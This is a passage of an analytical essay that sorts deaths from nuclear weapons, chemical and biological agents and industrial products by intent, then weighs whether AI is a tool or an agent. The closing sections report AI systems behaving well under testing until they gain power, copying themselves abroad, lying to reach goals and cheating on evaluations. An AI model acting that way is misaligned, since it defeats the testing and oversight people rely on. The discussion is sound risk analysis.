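None of these figures includes the deaths that nuclear weapons nearly caused. On January 24, 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and accidentally dropped two hydrogen bombs, each more than a hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. One came down by parachute and went through several of its arming steps. A government engineer who reviewed the case in 1969 concluded that one simple low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. Other specialists think the bomb was not so close to exploding.

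The political scientist Scott Sagan studied the records of American nuclear forces for *The Limits of Safety* (1993) to test normal accident theory against the view that well-run organizations can avoid disaster. No nuclear weapon had ever exploded by accident, which should have favored the second view, but he found so many close calls that he ended up closer to normal accident theory.

Several false alarms happened during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. A guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring caused the alarm to trigger the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and the pilots thought war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway, flashing his lights, to stop them. A few days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile on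 its way from Cuba to Florida, because someone had run a training tape just as a satellite came over the horizon.

Sagan also found that safety measures could create new dangers. In January 1968 a B-52 with four hydrogen bombs crashed near the American base at Thule, Greenland. The plane had been circling there so that its crew could check whether the base's early-warning radar was still standing if communications failed. If one of the bombs had exploded and destroyed the base, it would have looked to commanders in the United States like the start of a Soviet attack.

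The best-known Soviet case came on September 26, 1983, three weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. A new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve more than five missiles and told his superiors it was a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for rocket exhaust. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have reached the same conclusion without him. Nobody knows how likely that was, and the same uncertainty applies to every other near miss.

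Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model for the Probability of Nuclear War*, collected 60 historical incidents that might have led toward nuclear war. They also described 14 ways such a war could begin, which differ in whether a state intends to strike first, whether a crisis or conventional war comes beforehand, and whether there is a false alarm. They offered the list as a first step and did not calculate a probability from it.

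The list alone is consistent with very different levels of risk. If each of 60 independent incidents had a 1 percent chance of causing a war, the chance of avoiding war would be about 55 percent. If each had a 5 percent chance, the chance of avoiding war would be less than 5 percent. The record therefore counts against the most alarming view of these incidents, but it is compatible with a risk that no government would openly accept. It also makes the risk look slightly lower than it was, because after such a war there might be nobody left to compile the list.

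### Why a false alarm fits neither label

Suppose that Petrov had passed on the warning and Soviet leaders had fired at the United States. Each missile crew would have been trying to destroy its target. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a conditional purpose still counts as a purpose, so even a plan to kill millions of people if their country attacks first involves an intention to kill. The code generally excuses a mistake only when it removes the state of mind that the crime requires. Soviet leaders would have wrongly believed that an attack was coming, but they would have known what their own missiles would do. By this test the deaths would have been deliberate, even though nobody would have wanted the war and a better satellite could have prevented it.

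The scale still works when applied to each decision separately. The engineers who did not allow for sunlight on clouds may have been negligent. The governments that kept missiles ready to fire within minutes knew that this made a mistaken launch more likely, but they accepted the risk because they feared losing the missiles in a surprise attack. Only the people who responded to the faulty reading by ordering a launch would have aimed to kill.

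Whether harm is intended affects which precautions make sense. Keeping weapons away from malicious people would not have helped in 1983, because no one involved was malicious. Better sensors or a slower launch procedure would have helped, and a slower procedure also restrains a leader who wants to attack.

The remaining risk from nuclear technology may therefore have a different pattern from the deaths so far. Those deaths came mostly from the decision to bomb two cities and from fallout that governments tolerated, and the share from each depends on how harmful small doses of radiation are. The remaining risk comes mainly from war. A 2022 study by Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine. A one-in-a-thousand chance of that equals five million expected deaths, more than even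 the Norwegian estimates for testing.

Most of the well-known near misses involved error or confusion, but they are not enough evidence that this risk is mainly accidental. Technical failures are more likely to be recorded than a leader's private decision against a first strike, which may leave no trace. Hostile intentions also help make false alarms dangerous. Petrov's superiors might have believed the satellite warning because they thought the United States might attack them. France has had missiles that could reach American cities for decades, but American officials would have assumed that a warning of a French attack on Washington was a computer error.

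## Chemicals, biology and industrial products sorted by intent

Governments have owned nearly all the world's dangerous nuclear technology, so nuclear history mostly shows what governments wanted and tolerated. Chemicals, germs and ordinary products have had many more owners, including companies, cults and drivers, so they are a broader test of the scale of intent.

### Fritz Haber's ammonia and his gas

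In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber developed a way to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air and sold it to the company BASF, according to the First World War encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. Ammonia is the raw material for artificial fertilizer and is also needed to make explosives. The Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *Fritz Haber 1868-1934* credits the process with feeding roughly half of the people alive today. In 1914 Germany relied on Chilean nitrates for both fertilizer and explosives, and a British blockade threatened the supply. *From Berlin-Dahlem to the Fronts of World War I* (Friedrich and James, 2017) reports the common view that without Haber's process the German army would have run out of munitions in 1915.

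Haber volunteered for war work that August. When the armies dug trenches, he proposed attacking them with chlorine, and he told the High Command that gas would end the war quickly and save far more lives than it took. On April 22, 1915, German troops released the gas near Ypres in Belgium, reportedly killing about 1,000 soldiers and injuring about 5,000. They captured 60 guns and much ground, but their commanders had doubted the weapon and had too few reserves to follow up. Britain and France expanded their own gas programs within months, and the war lasted another three and a half years.

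By the end of the First World War, Haber's institute in Berlin had about 2,000 staff working on gas and on protection against it. The historian Fritz Stern called it "a kind of forerunner of the Manhattan Project", which was about a hundred times larger. Otto Hahn, who later discovered fission, and James Franck both served in the gas units at Ypres. Franck had already seen gas start an arms race when his Chicago committee warned in 1945 that a surprise atomic attack would do the same.

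*Chemical Warfare Through the Ages* (Honeyman, Heslop and colleagues, 2025) puts gas deaths in the First World War at 90,000, and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Chemical Weapons* gives nearly 100,000. Either figure is about 1 percent of the 9.7 million soldiers who died in the war (Oman Observer, *Poison gas*). These deaths belong at the top of the scale of intent because the armies that used lethal gas aimed to kill. Haber hoped that gas would save lives, but that doesn't change the ranking, just as the same hope didn't change it for Hiroshima.

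Haber's ammonia process is harder to classify by intent. It kept the German guns supplied, and shells killed far more people than gas, so the fertilizer process probably contributed to more deliberate killing than the gas did. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's *200 Years of Pioneering Spirit* also attributes roughly 800,000 German deaths from malnutrition to a wartime shift that left farmers short of fertilizer. The blockade also contributed to these deaths, but if the shift caused even an eighth of them, it killed about as many people as gas did.

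### A pesticide that became a murder weapon

Zyklon B was a fumigant for killing pests. The Nazis adapted it from a pesticide that Haber's institute had developed, according to A+E Networks' *the nobel laureate who pioneered chemical warfare*, and their victims included members of his extended family. In September 1941 the SS tested it on about 850 prisoners at Auschwitz and then chose it as the camp's means of mass murder, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Gassing Operations*. This was misuse even under Shah and colleagues' narrow definition, which requires the user to go against the developer's intent. In 1946 a British military court condemned two executives of a firm that had sold Zyklon B to the SS, after finding that they had known what the SS used it for.

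The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *How Many People did the Nazis Murder?* counts about 2.7 million Jews murdered at five killing centers, about a million of them at Auschwitz. The other four used carbon monoxide, mostly from engines, rather than Zyklon B. The Germans and their collaborators murdered about 2 million more Jews in mass shootings and related massacres, so they did not depend on Zyklon B, or even on gas. But gas made the killing easier. They began using gas vans after men in the shooting squads complained of mental anguish, and they found that gassing also cost less. Nobody can say how many victims would have survived without gas, because the regime was determined to kill them all and had other means.

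Honeyman and colleagues found 121 uses of chemical weapons between 10,000 BCE and 2023 and give a total of 2.93 million deaths. That total wrongly includes everyone who died in the Iran–Iraq War and the Syrian civil war. By their own evidence, chemical weapons killed about 30,000 people in the first and at least 1,514 in the second. Correcting this lowers the total to about 1.76 million, of whom 1.6 million died in Nazi camps. Using the museum's higher figure for the killing centers would raise it again to about 2.9 million.

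By either figure, one government did most of the killing. Terrorists, cults and other private killers account for fewer than 2,000 of the recorded deaths. More than half of those deaths occurred at Jonestown, Guyana, in 1978, where 913 members of a cult died of cyanide poisoning.

Not every case on the list was an attempt to kill. In October 2002, Russian forces filled a Moscow theater with an incapacitating drug to end a hostage crisis. Estimates of the death toll range from 125 to 244, and officials made things worse by being slow to tell doctors what the drug was. The forces were reckless with the hostages' lives, but they meant to knock people out, not kill the hostages.

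### Bhopal

On the night of December 2, 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate, a highly poisonous pesticide ingredient, at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. A cloud of gas spread over the city. *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005) reports at least 3,800 immediate deaths and cites estimates of up to 10,000 deaths within days and 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths over the next two decades. *Neurocognitive function in women affected by the Bhopal gas disaster* gives a lower estimate of 2,500 to 5,000 deaths, and *Long-term health and human capital effects of in utero exposure* gives a higher one of as many as 30,000.

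The plant had equipment that might have limited the leak, but none of it was working. The device for neutralizing escaping gas had been off for three weeks, and the flare for burning gas had been out of service for three months. The refrigeration unit had no coolant because the plant was using it elsewhere. Demand for pesticides had fallen, and the company was trying to get rid of the plant. Local officials knew about safety problems but hesitated to burden a large employer. According to *The export of hazardous industries in 2015*, large German and Japanese chemical companies would not store methyl isocyanate in large tanks.

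Several failures combined at Bhopal, as Perrow's theory of normal accidents would predict. But Bhopal also involved recklessness, because somebody decided to keep the plant running while its safety systems were out of use for weeks. The operators at Three Mile Island, by contrast, did not know that their valve was stuck. Competition also contributed to the Bhopal disaster, because it had pushed Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary into making dangerous ingredients on site instead of importing them in small quantities.

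Union Carbide blamed a saboteur, but numerous independent sources disputed this. If it were true, part of the harm would move toward the top of the scale, though a saboteur would probably have killed far fewer people at a plant with working safeguards. The company also had an obvious interest in the claim, since one person's sabotage is easier for a business to defend than its own maintenance record.

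### Germ weapons and laboratory leaks

Japan used biological weapons in war on a larger scale than any other modern state. From the 1930s until 1945, its army's Unit 731 infected prisoners in occupied China and spread plague and other diseases among civilians. Historians usually estimate that its experiments killed 3,000 or more people. Estimates of deaths from the attacks range from tens of thousands to several hundred thousand, and are hard to narrow because plague and cholera also spread naturally in wartime China. In 2002 a Tokyo court accepted that the attacks had happened but refused the victims compensation.

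The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the biodefense researcher Bruce Ivins had sent them. In 2011 a panel of the National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from.

An accident with the same germ killed many more people. In April 1979, staff at a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it, and anthrax drifted over the area. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) gives an official toll of 66 deaths. Witnesses spoke of about 105, and the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the accident only 13 years later. The leak was negligent,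 but the plant existed only because the government wanted anthrax weapons.

The influenza outbreak of 1977 may have killed many more people than the Sverdlovsk accident. H1N1 flu, which had disappeared in 1957, turned up in northeastern China that May and spread around the world. Its genes were almost identical to those of viruses from about 1950. Flu viruses change constantly as they circulate, so this one had probably been frozen for most of the intervening years. According to *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences*, the most likely source was a laboratory accident or a trial of a live vaccine. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* attributes the outbreak to probable negligence, and notes that experts at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting had urged extreme caution with live vaccines of this kind a year earlier.

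The case is still unresolved. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* describes the laboratory theories as unconfirmed. *The Modes of Evolutionary Emergence of Primal and Late Pandemic Influenza Virus* accepts that a leak is possible but notes that one stretch of the virus's genes resembles a different strain, from 1947, so the two strains may have mixed, perhaps in nature. It also argues that a laboratory responsible for the leak would have known and said so by now. That argument is weak, given how long the Soviet government hid the truth about Sverdlovsk.

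Most people who caught the 1977 flu were young and had a mild illness, and estimates of the death toll vary widely. Many writers repeat the figure of 700,000 deaths worldwide, which comes from a 2009 paper by Martin Michaelis and colleagues. If that is right and a laboratory was the source, one mistake killed more people than Japan's attacks did by most estimates.

Most known laboratory accidents have been much smaller. Dhawan and colleagues list 70 leaks between 1901 and 2024, of which 56 infected people in the community and 29 caused deaths. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a study of 309 laboratory infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021, eight of them fatal. Procedural mistakes accounted for 69 percent. The SARS virus escaped from laboratories in Asia six times in 2003 and 2004 and killed one person. In 2019 a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired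 disinfectant and infected more than 10,000 people with brucellosis, though officials reported no deaths.

There have been near misses too. In 2005 a program for testing laboratories' skills accidentally sent samples of H2N2, a flu virus that had not circulated since 1968, to laboratories in 18 countries. Health authorities told the recipients to destroy the samples.

The origin of COVID-19 remains unresolved. A WHO advisory group concluded that the weight of the available evidence suggested the virus had spread from animals, but it could not rule out a laboratory leak. China had not supplied early genetic sequences or details of safety at Wuhan's laboratories (WHO, 2025). In February 2026, 23 of the group's original members repeated in Nature's *COVID’s origins* that no one could be certain without more data. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) nevertheless presents a leak as the true origin.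 Carlson (2026) reported in *Animal spillover?* that the argument revived in July 2026 with the release of the pandemic diaries of Anthony Fauci, a former senior US health official.

### How the harm from leaded gasoline became accepted harm

Leaded gasoline moved along the scale of intent while the product hardly changed. As an earlier section described, scientists had warned its makers before it went on sale in 1923. The makers knew that the additive, tetraethyl lead, was poisonous to handle, but nobody had measured how decades of breathing small amounts of lead from exhaust would affect the public. The makers were therefore reckless toward workers from the start and at least negligent toward everyone else.

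In October 1924 workers at a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, began to hallucinate and have convulsions. Five died, according to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*. The following April the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted in a speech, quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, that lead poisoning would "come on so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline before the public and the government noticed.

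The US Public Health Service held a hearing that May, and the makers suspended sales. A government committee then examined drivers and garage workers for several months and found no good grounds for a ban. It warned that the danger might grow with wider use and recommended further studies, but the government left most of that research to the industry. From then on, the makers had been warned about the risk to the public, so they were reckless even if they sincerely believed it was small.

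Better evidence came slowly. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead. In February 1972 the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed its first health-based limits on lead in gasoline, reasoning that the law did not require irrefutable proof of harm. The official who wrote the proposal struggled to find scientists willing to support it in public, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*. A national survey later found that the average lead level in Americans' blood fell 37 percent between 1976 and 1980, closely tracking the decline in leaded gasoline.

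After that survey, anyone who sold leaded gasoline in large quantities could be practically certain that it was poisoning people, so the harm to the public had become accepted harm. Sales for cars continued until 2021, when Algeria became the last country to stop them. In 2010 Innospec, a maker of tetraethyl lead, pleaded guilty to bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to protect its sales.

*Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* reports that leaded gasoline, at its peak, raised the lead in airborne particles to between 100 and 2,600 times the expected natural level. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* refers to millions of premature deaths. The UN Environment Programme credits the end of leaded gasoline with preventing more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year. The WHO attributes about 1.5 million deaths in 2021 to lead from all sources, mostly through heart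 disease. Nobody knows what share of those deaths was caused by lead from old exhaust fumes.

### CFCs, asbestos, tobacco, roads and smoke

Thomas Midgley, who discovered the leaded additive, also led the development of CFCs for refrigerators in 1928. CFCs replaced gases that could poison or burn people in their kitchens, and no reasonable chemist of the time would have thought of the ozone layer. This is the best example of harm that nobody could have foreseen, which is rare among the major cases. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy ozone, which blocks ultraviolet light, and 13 years later governments agreed to limit CFCs. In 1996 Harry Slaper and colleagues estimated in Nature that skin cancer could have quadrupled by 2100 without restrictions. With the restrictions then in force, they expected a peak increase of almost 10 percent.

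Asbestos and tobacco followed the pattern of leaded gasoline. British factory inspectors reported the danger of asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last kind until 1999. The WHO attributes more than 200,000 deaths a year to asbestos exposure at work. As rich countries restricted asbestos, sellers turned to poorer ones. In 2005, Broughton put India's use at around 100,000 tons a year. Union Carbide, the owner of the Bhopal plant, mined asbestos until 1985.

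Large studies linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950. In 1954 American tobacco companies published a joint statement that questioned the evidence and promised research. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that they had deceived the public for decades. The companies deceived people deliberately, but killing smokers was not their purpose, since each death lost them a customer. The WHO estimates that tobacco killed 100 million people in the twentieth century and now kills more than 7 million a year.

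Road deaths, like deaths from the bomb tests, are hard to sort by intent. Almost every crash is an accident, and the driver may have done nothing wrong. But a large country's transport ministry can be practically certain that more than a thousand people will die on the country's roads next year, and can estimate how many fewer would die at lower speeds. The WHO counted 1.19 million road deaths in 2021. In a 2024 review, Patrick Miner and colleagues estimated that cars and the traffic system built around them have killed 60 to 80 million people since cars were invented.

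Outdoor air pollution is even harder to blame on anyone in particular, because no single driver, farmer or power station makes much difference to the air in a city. The harm is both accepted and structural. The WHO estimates that outdoor air pollution caused 4.2 million deaths in 2019. Estimates of deaths from fossil fuel pollution alone range from about 1 million a year in a 2021 study led by Erin McDuffie to 5.1 million in a 2023 study led by Jos Lelieveld.

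### Four ways to count the deaths

The table's last column compares each technology with the nearest alternative people could have used. It gives judgments instead of numbers because nobody can observe what would have happened if people had chosen differently.

| Case | Main position on the scale | Total deaths | Worst single event | Deaths per year now | Deaths it added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
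| Gas in the First World War | Aim | 90,000 to 100,000 | About 1,000 at Ypres | None | Few, since shells could have killed many of the same men |
| Nazi gassing | Aim | About 2.7 million at the killing centers | About 6,000 a day at Auschwitz at its height | None | Unknown |
| Other chemical attacks | Mostly aim | About 70,000 | About 5,000 at Halabja, Iraq, in 1988 | Few | Unknown |
| Bhopal | Recklessness | 2,500 to 30,000 | 3,800 at once, up to 10,000 within days | Uncertain | Nearly all |
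| Japan's germ warfare | Aim | Tens to hundreds of thousands | Uncertain | None | Uncertain |
| Anthrax letters | Aim | 5 | 5 | None | Nearly all |
| Sverdlovsk | Negligence | 66 or more | 66 or more | None | Nearly all |
| 1977 influenza | Negligence, if a laboratory was the source | Perhaps 700,000 | The whole outbreak | None | Uncertain, since another flu was circulating |
| Leaded gasoline | Recklessness, then acceptance | Millions | 5 at Bayway | Part of 1.5 million from all lead | Nearly all, since other additives existed |
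| CFCs | Unforeseeable, then recklessness | Unknown | None | Unknown | Uncertain, since the older gases also killed |
| Asbestos | Acceptance | Millions | None | More than 200,000 | Most |
| Tobacco | Acceptance | 100 million by 2000, and over 100 million since | None | More than 7 million | Nearly all |
| Road traffic | Acceptance | 60 to 80 million | Hundreds | 1.19 million | Uncertain |
| Outdoor air pollution | Acceptance | Around 100 million since 1990, from annual estimates | 4,000 to 12,000 in the London smog of 1952 | 4.2 million | Uncertain in the past, most today |

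Accepted harm accounts for by far the most deaths. Tobacco alone has killed dozens of times as many people as all the deliberate chemical and biological killing in the table. The estimates for tobacco and pollution overlap and are statistical, like the fallout figures, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of ten or more to change the ranking.

The worst single events were mostly deliberate. At its height, Auschwitz killed about as many people every two days as the Bhopal disaster did in its first few days, by the highest estimate for Bhopal. Adding nuclear weapons would strengthen this result, because nothing in the table killed as many people in a day as the Hiroshima bomb. The possible exception is the 1977 influenza, an accident that would rank first if a laboratory released it and a worldwide outbreak counts as one event.

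Accepted harm exceeds deliberate harm by an even wider margin when measured by current deaths per year. Tobacco, air pollution and traffic together kill on the order of ten million people a year, after some allowance for overlap. The known chemical attacks in Syria killed about 125 people a year over the campaign's twelve years. But a low recent death rate from weapons is not very reassuring, because one successful attack with a contagious germ could change it.

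Counting only deaths that would not otherwise have happened narrows the gap between accepted and deliberate harm. Cars replaced horses, which also killed people, and ambulances save some people who would otherwise die. Coal and oil have heated homes and powered hospitals, so the lives they saved must be subtracted from the deaths they caused. Smoking has no comparable benefit, and leaded gasoline had substitutes, so nearly all the deaths they caused were additional. The deliberate total also falls, because attackers could have done much of the killing with other weapons. Accepted harm still accounts for more deaths, mainly because of tobacco.

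These cases are all consistent with the broad claim by Lazar and colleagues about people who use technology to gain wealth and power, and the histories of tobacco and lead support it well. But those two histories count against the narrower claim that people intended most of the harm.

### How the choice of cases changes the answer

A different choice of cases, made in good faith, could reverse this result. A list limited to chemical and biological weapons, with laboratory leaks and Bhopal for comparison, would put deliberate harm far ahead in total deaths, at around three million. Adding guns, shells and conventional bombs would have a similar effect. The two world wars killed tens of millions of people, many of them with explosives, and including those wars might make deliberate harm rival tobacco over the first half of the twentieth century. The table omits these weapons because it covers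 particular fields, so their absence doesn't show that they are unimportant.

Tobacco arguably does not belong on a list of dangerous technologies, since smokers choose to smoke, though many began as children and became addicted. Without tobacco, accepted harm would still be ahead in total deaths and current deaths because of air pollution, which people in cities do not choose to breathe. Leaving tobacco out would make a larger difference to the count of added deaths, where the argument would depend mostly on leaded gasoline and asbestos.

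Fame also affects which cases people choose. Bhopal is a standard example in books about risk, but Broughton reports that pesticide poisoning kills at least 22,000 people in India every year, about as many as Bhopal killed over two decades. Many of those deaths are suicides, so they can't all be classed as accidents or accepted harm.

Secrecy hides other cases altogether. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* notes that existing lists of laboratory accidents are incomplete, partly because they rely on self-reporting. In 1955 an American company, Cutter Laboratories, sold polio vaccine containing live virus, which paralyzed 164 people and killed 10. Dhawan and colleagues write that another manufacturer's vaccine caused 37 cases of polio and that the report on those cases stayed confidential. Governments hide weapons programs too, so it is hard to say whether secrecy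 hides more accidental harm or more deliberate harm.

COVID-19 would make the largest difference of any single case. It killed an estimated 20 million people, according to AFP's *WHO says all Covid origin theories still open* (2025). It belongs in the table only if a laboratory was involved. If it came from a research accident, accidents would have killed several times as many people as all the deliberate chemical and biological attacks in the table, and the worst single event would be an accident even with Hiroshima included. China has not shared the records that could help settle the question.

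## Whether AI is a tool or an agent, and which history then applies

Classifying harm as deliberate or accidental works for chlorine and leaded gasoline because only the people involved had intentions. If AI is also a tool, the history of tools is the right comparison, and AI will cause harm in the same ways earlier tools did. But if an AI system is an agent, meaning it can pursue ends of its own, it could intend harm that no human wants. That harm would be deliberate for the system but accidental for its developers, and no past technology offers a close precedent.

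AI companies also use "agent" in a weaker sense, for products that carry out long tasks with little supervision, such as writing and testing a program. These products may have no goals except those their users give them. Such products already exist, so the dispute is about the stronger sense.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for the tool view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Narayanan also co-wrote the 2023 essay with Lazar about people who use technology to gain power. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that AI is like electricity or the internet, which changed the world without acquiring a will. They expect AI's effects to take decades because organizations adapt slowly. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central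 power station, until owners redesigned them around production lines.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument separates capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. A very capable system has little power if nobody gives it money, machines or passwords. People who fear superintelligence usually assume that capable systems will get power anyway, so they try to give the systems good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep the systems from getting power, using methods from older kinds of engineering, such as giving each system only the access its job requires, making its actions reversible, and adding circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a preset limit. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

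Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative" in an unusual sense, meaning that the true risk may be zero and researchers could find out whether it is. They think it is like the asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the matter. By contrast, no measurement could settle an estimate that nuclear war has a 10 percent chance of happening in the next decade.

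Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker on testing. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. They answer that organizations try a system on minor jobs first. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them, and its owner would switch it off long before anyone let it run a factory. This is a good way to find bad tools, which behave the same whether or not anyone is watching, but an agent that knew it was being tested might behave well until it had more power. They acknowledge this objection and call deception "a mere engineering problem", which developers can work on by examining a system's internals and using other AI systems to catch it. They may be right, but safety would then depend on how well those methods work, and we can learn little about that from the history of how companies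 adopted earlier technologies.

For AI accidents, they think nuclear power is a better comparison than nuclear weapons. States raced to build bombs but not reactors, since a country that runs a reactor carelessly suffers most of the harm itself. They leave military AI out of their analysis. The comparison seems fair for a faulty AI system in a hospital. It is less reassuring about a system that copies itself onto computers abroad, and even Chernobyl's fallout crossed borders.

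Narayanan and Kapoor also write that there is "no useful reference class" for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, although they rely on past technologies to predict how fast AI will spread. The two positions are compatible, because the history of technology can show that adoption is usually slow without showing how likely a disaster is. But then it cannot show that a disaster is unlikely, either. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects to inferring from AI's gradual effects that it is continuous with earlier technologies. That objection is correct, since a fundamentally different technology can also arrive slowly.

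The follow-up guide explained that the original essay barely discussed AI systems improving themselves because outside bottlenecks would remain. By November 2026, self-improvement was first on their research agenda. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say they take the automation of AI research seriously and want to measure progress toward it. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see a growing gap between tasks with easily checked results and open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had produced. They still expect human and organizational change to set the pace of AI's effects, and they want society to become more resilient to whatever goes wrong.

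The 2026 essay opens with four theses. The first is that AI is a general-purpose technology, and the others concern bottlenecks, institutions and defenses. None of them is the claim that AI systems lack aims. Much of the argument could therefore still be correct if some systems turned out to have aims, provided that the limits around those systems held.

### Aaronson's argument from the Second World War

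In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then spending a year at OpenAI, first says it is entirely plausible that AI will remain a tool that can no more plot against people than Windows 11 can. He then considers the possibility that AI systems will have aims, and asks why anyone should expect bad ones. He admits that his answer is partly emotional, because fearing a being for its cleverness reminded him of the school bullies and dictators who had persecuted clever people.

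The rest of the post is about the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. Aaronson says he believes at most in a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", a play on the right angle between orthogonal lines. He accepts that an intelligent person can lack decent goals, as a brilliant person who cares mainly about heroin does, but thinks something usually has to cause this. He argues that education has improved people's goals as well as their abilities, and helped to end slavery and emancipate women. The paperclip-making AI of the thought experiment would have to master moral philosophy to deceive people, yet never use it to question its own instructions. Aaronson accepts that this is possible but denies that it is trivial. He also doubts that powerful AI systems will have a single fixed goal, since it is hard to say what ChatGPT's goal is.

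He then describes the Second World War as a "civilization-scale test of the Orthogonality Thesis". The Allies had Oppenheimer, Szilard, Bohr, Fermi, Bethe and Turing, along with the philosophers Bertrand Russell and Karl Popper. He says the professors who supported Hitler were mostly second-rate, with a few exceptions such as the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan. In his view, the more moral side won partly because its morality attracted smarter and more thoughtful people. Aaronson calls this perhaps his best reason for optimism. He put the chance that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction at around 2 percent, and thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity.

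These scientists came to the Allied side because of persecution, which is a problem for the argument. In 1933 Germany began to dismiss Jewish scientists from its universities, and Fermi left Italy in 1938 after new racial laws threatened his wife. They would have had to flee whatever they thought of fascism, so their arrival shows that persecution drives talent away but does not show that intelligence improves anybody's goals. The Allies also included Stalin's Soviet Union, which had excellent physicists and did most of the fighting against the German army. Haber, Hahn and Franck, who each won a Nobel Prize, had all worked on German poison gas in the First World War.

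Even if the better side did get the better scientists, those scientists built the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and only Rotblat left on moral grounds. Aaronson could correctly reply that it was far better for the Allies to have the bomb than for Hitler to have it. But that is a reason to prefer one owner of a weapon over another. It offers little reassurance to people living near a much stronger agent with decent aims, because an AI system with values as good as Oppenheimer's might still do something terrible for a reason it considered sufficient.

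Aaronson himself gives an exception, writing that the world would surely be better if A. Q. Khan had never learned to build nuclear weapons. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who trained in Europe, took centrifuge designs from a Dutch plant in the 1970s and later supplied the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. One exception matters a great deal when the knowledge is this dangerous. Amodei relies on a similar correlation when he says that people with the skill to make a plague rarely want to. AI would make exceptions more serious because a company runs many copies of the same model. If the model's goals were bad, every copy would have them, whereas Khan's colleagues did not all share his goals.

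The hardest step in the argument is extending it from people to trained systems. Evolution gave almost everyone some capacity for sympathy, and education builds on it. JimV made a similar point in a comment on the post, noting that evolution supplied human drives while engineers will have to supply an AI system's, and Aaronson agreed. A system could learn everything people have written about kindness without coming to care about it, as a historian can learn about a religion without believing in it.

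Still, language models learn from human writing, and developers then train them further to behave decently. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* says the most advanced systems "seem much more human" than the early theorists of AI risk could have anticipated. This somewhat supports Aaronson's view, although sounding human is poor evidence of having human motives. Aaronson gave an example in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts an AI safety podcast. A Google chatbot had convinced an engineer that it was sentient by describing its loneliness, but Aaronson said it would have played Spider-Man just as readily.

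### How Aaronson changed his mind

In the same interview, Aaronson told Filan he would worry more if an AI system deceived people for some purpose of its own, copied itself across the internet or covered its tracks. He also wanted a measure of ability on which people could recognize superhuman performance and agree in advance what level would be dangerous. He thought unsolved mathematical problems might come close to such a measure, such as the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. He would be reassured if AI systems grew more powerful but remained "clearly still tools".

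By 2025 Aaronson wanted much more caution. His post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, named after the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, notes that AI systems had already lied to people to achieve a goal and cheated on their own evaluations. He was still far less confident of doom than Yudkowsky and Soares, and thought their story about self-replicating nanotechnology must leave out some practical bottlenecks. But he agreed that governments should be more careful, and regretted not having reached this position sooner. He still did not know whether an AI system's goals are independent of its abilities in a way that matters in practice.

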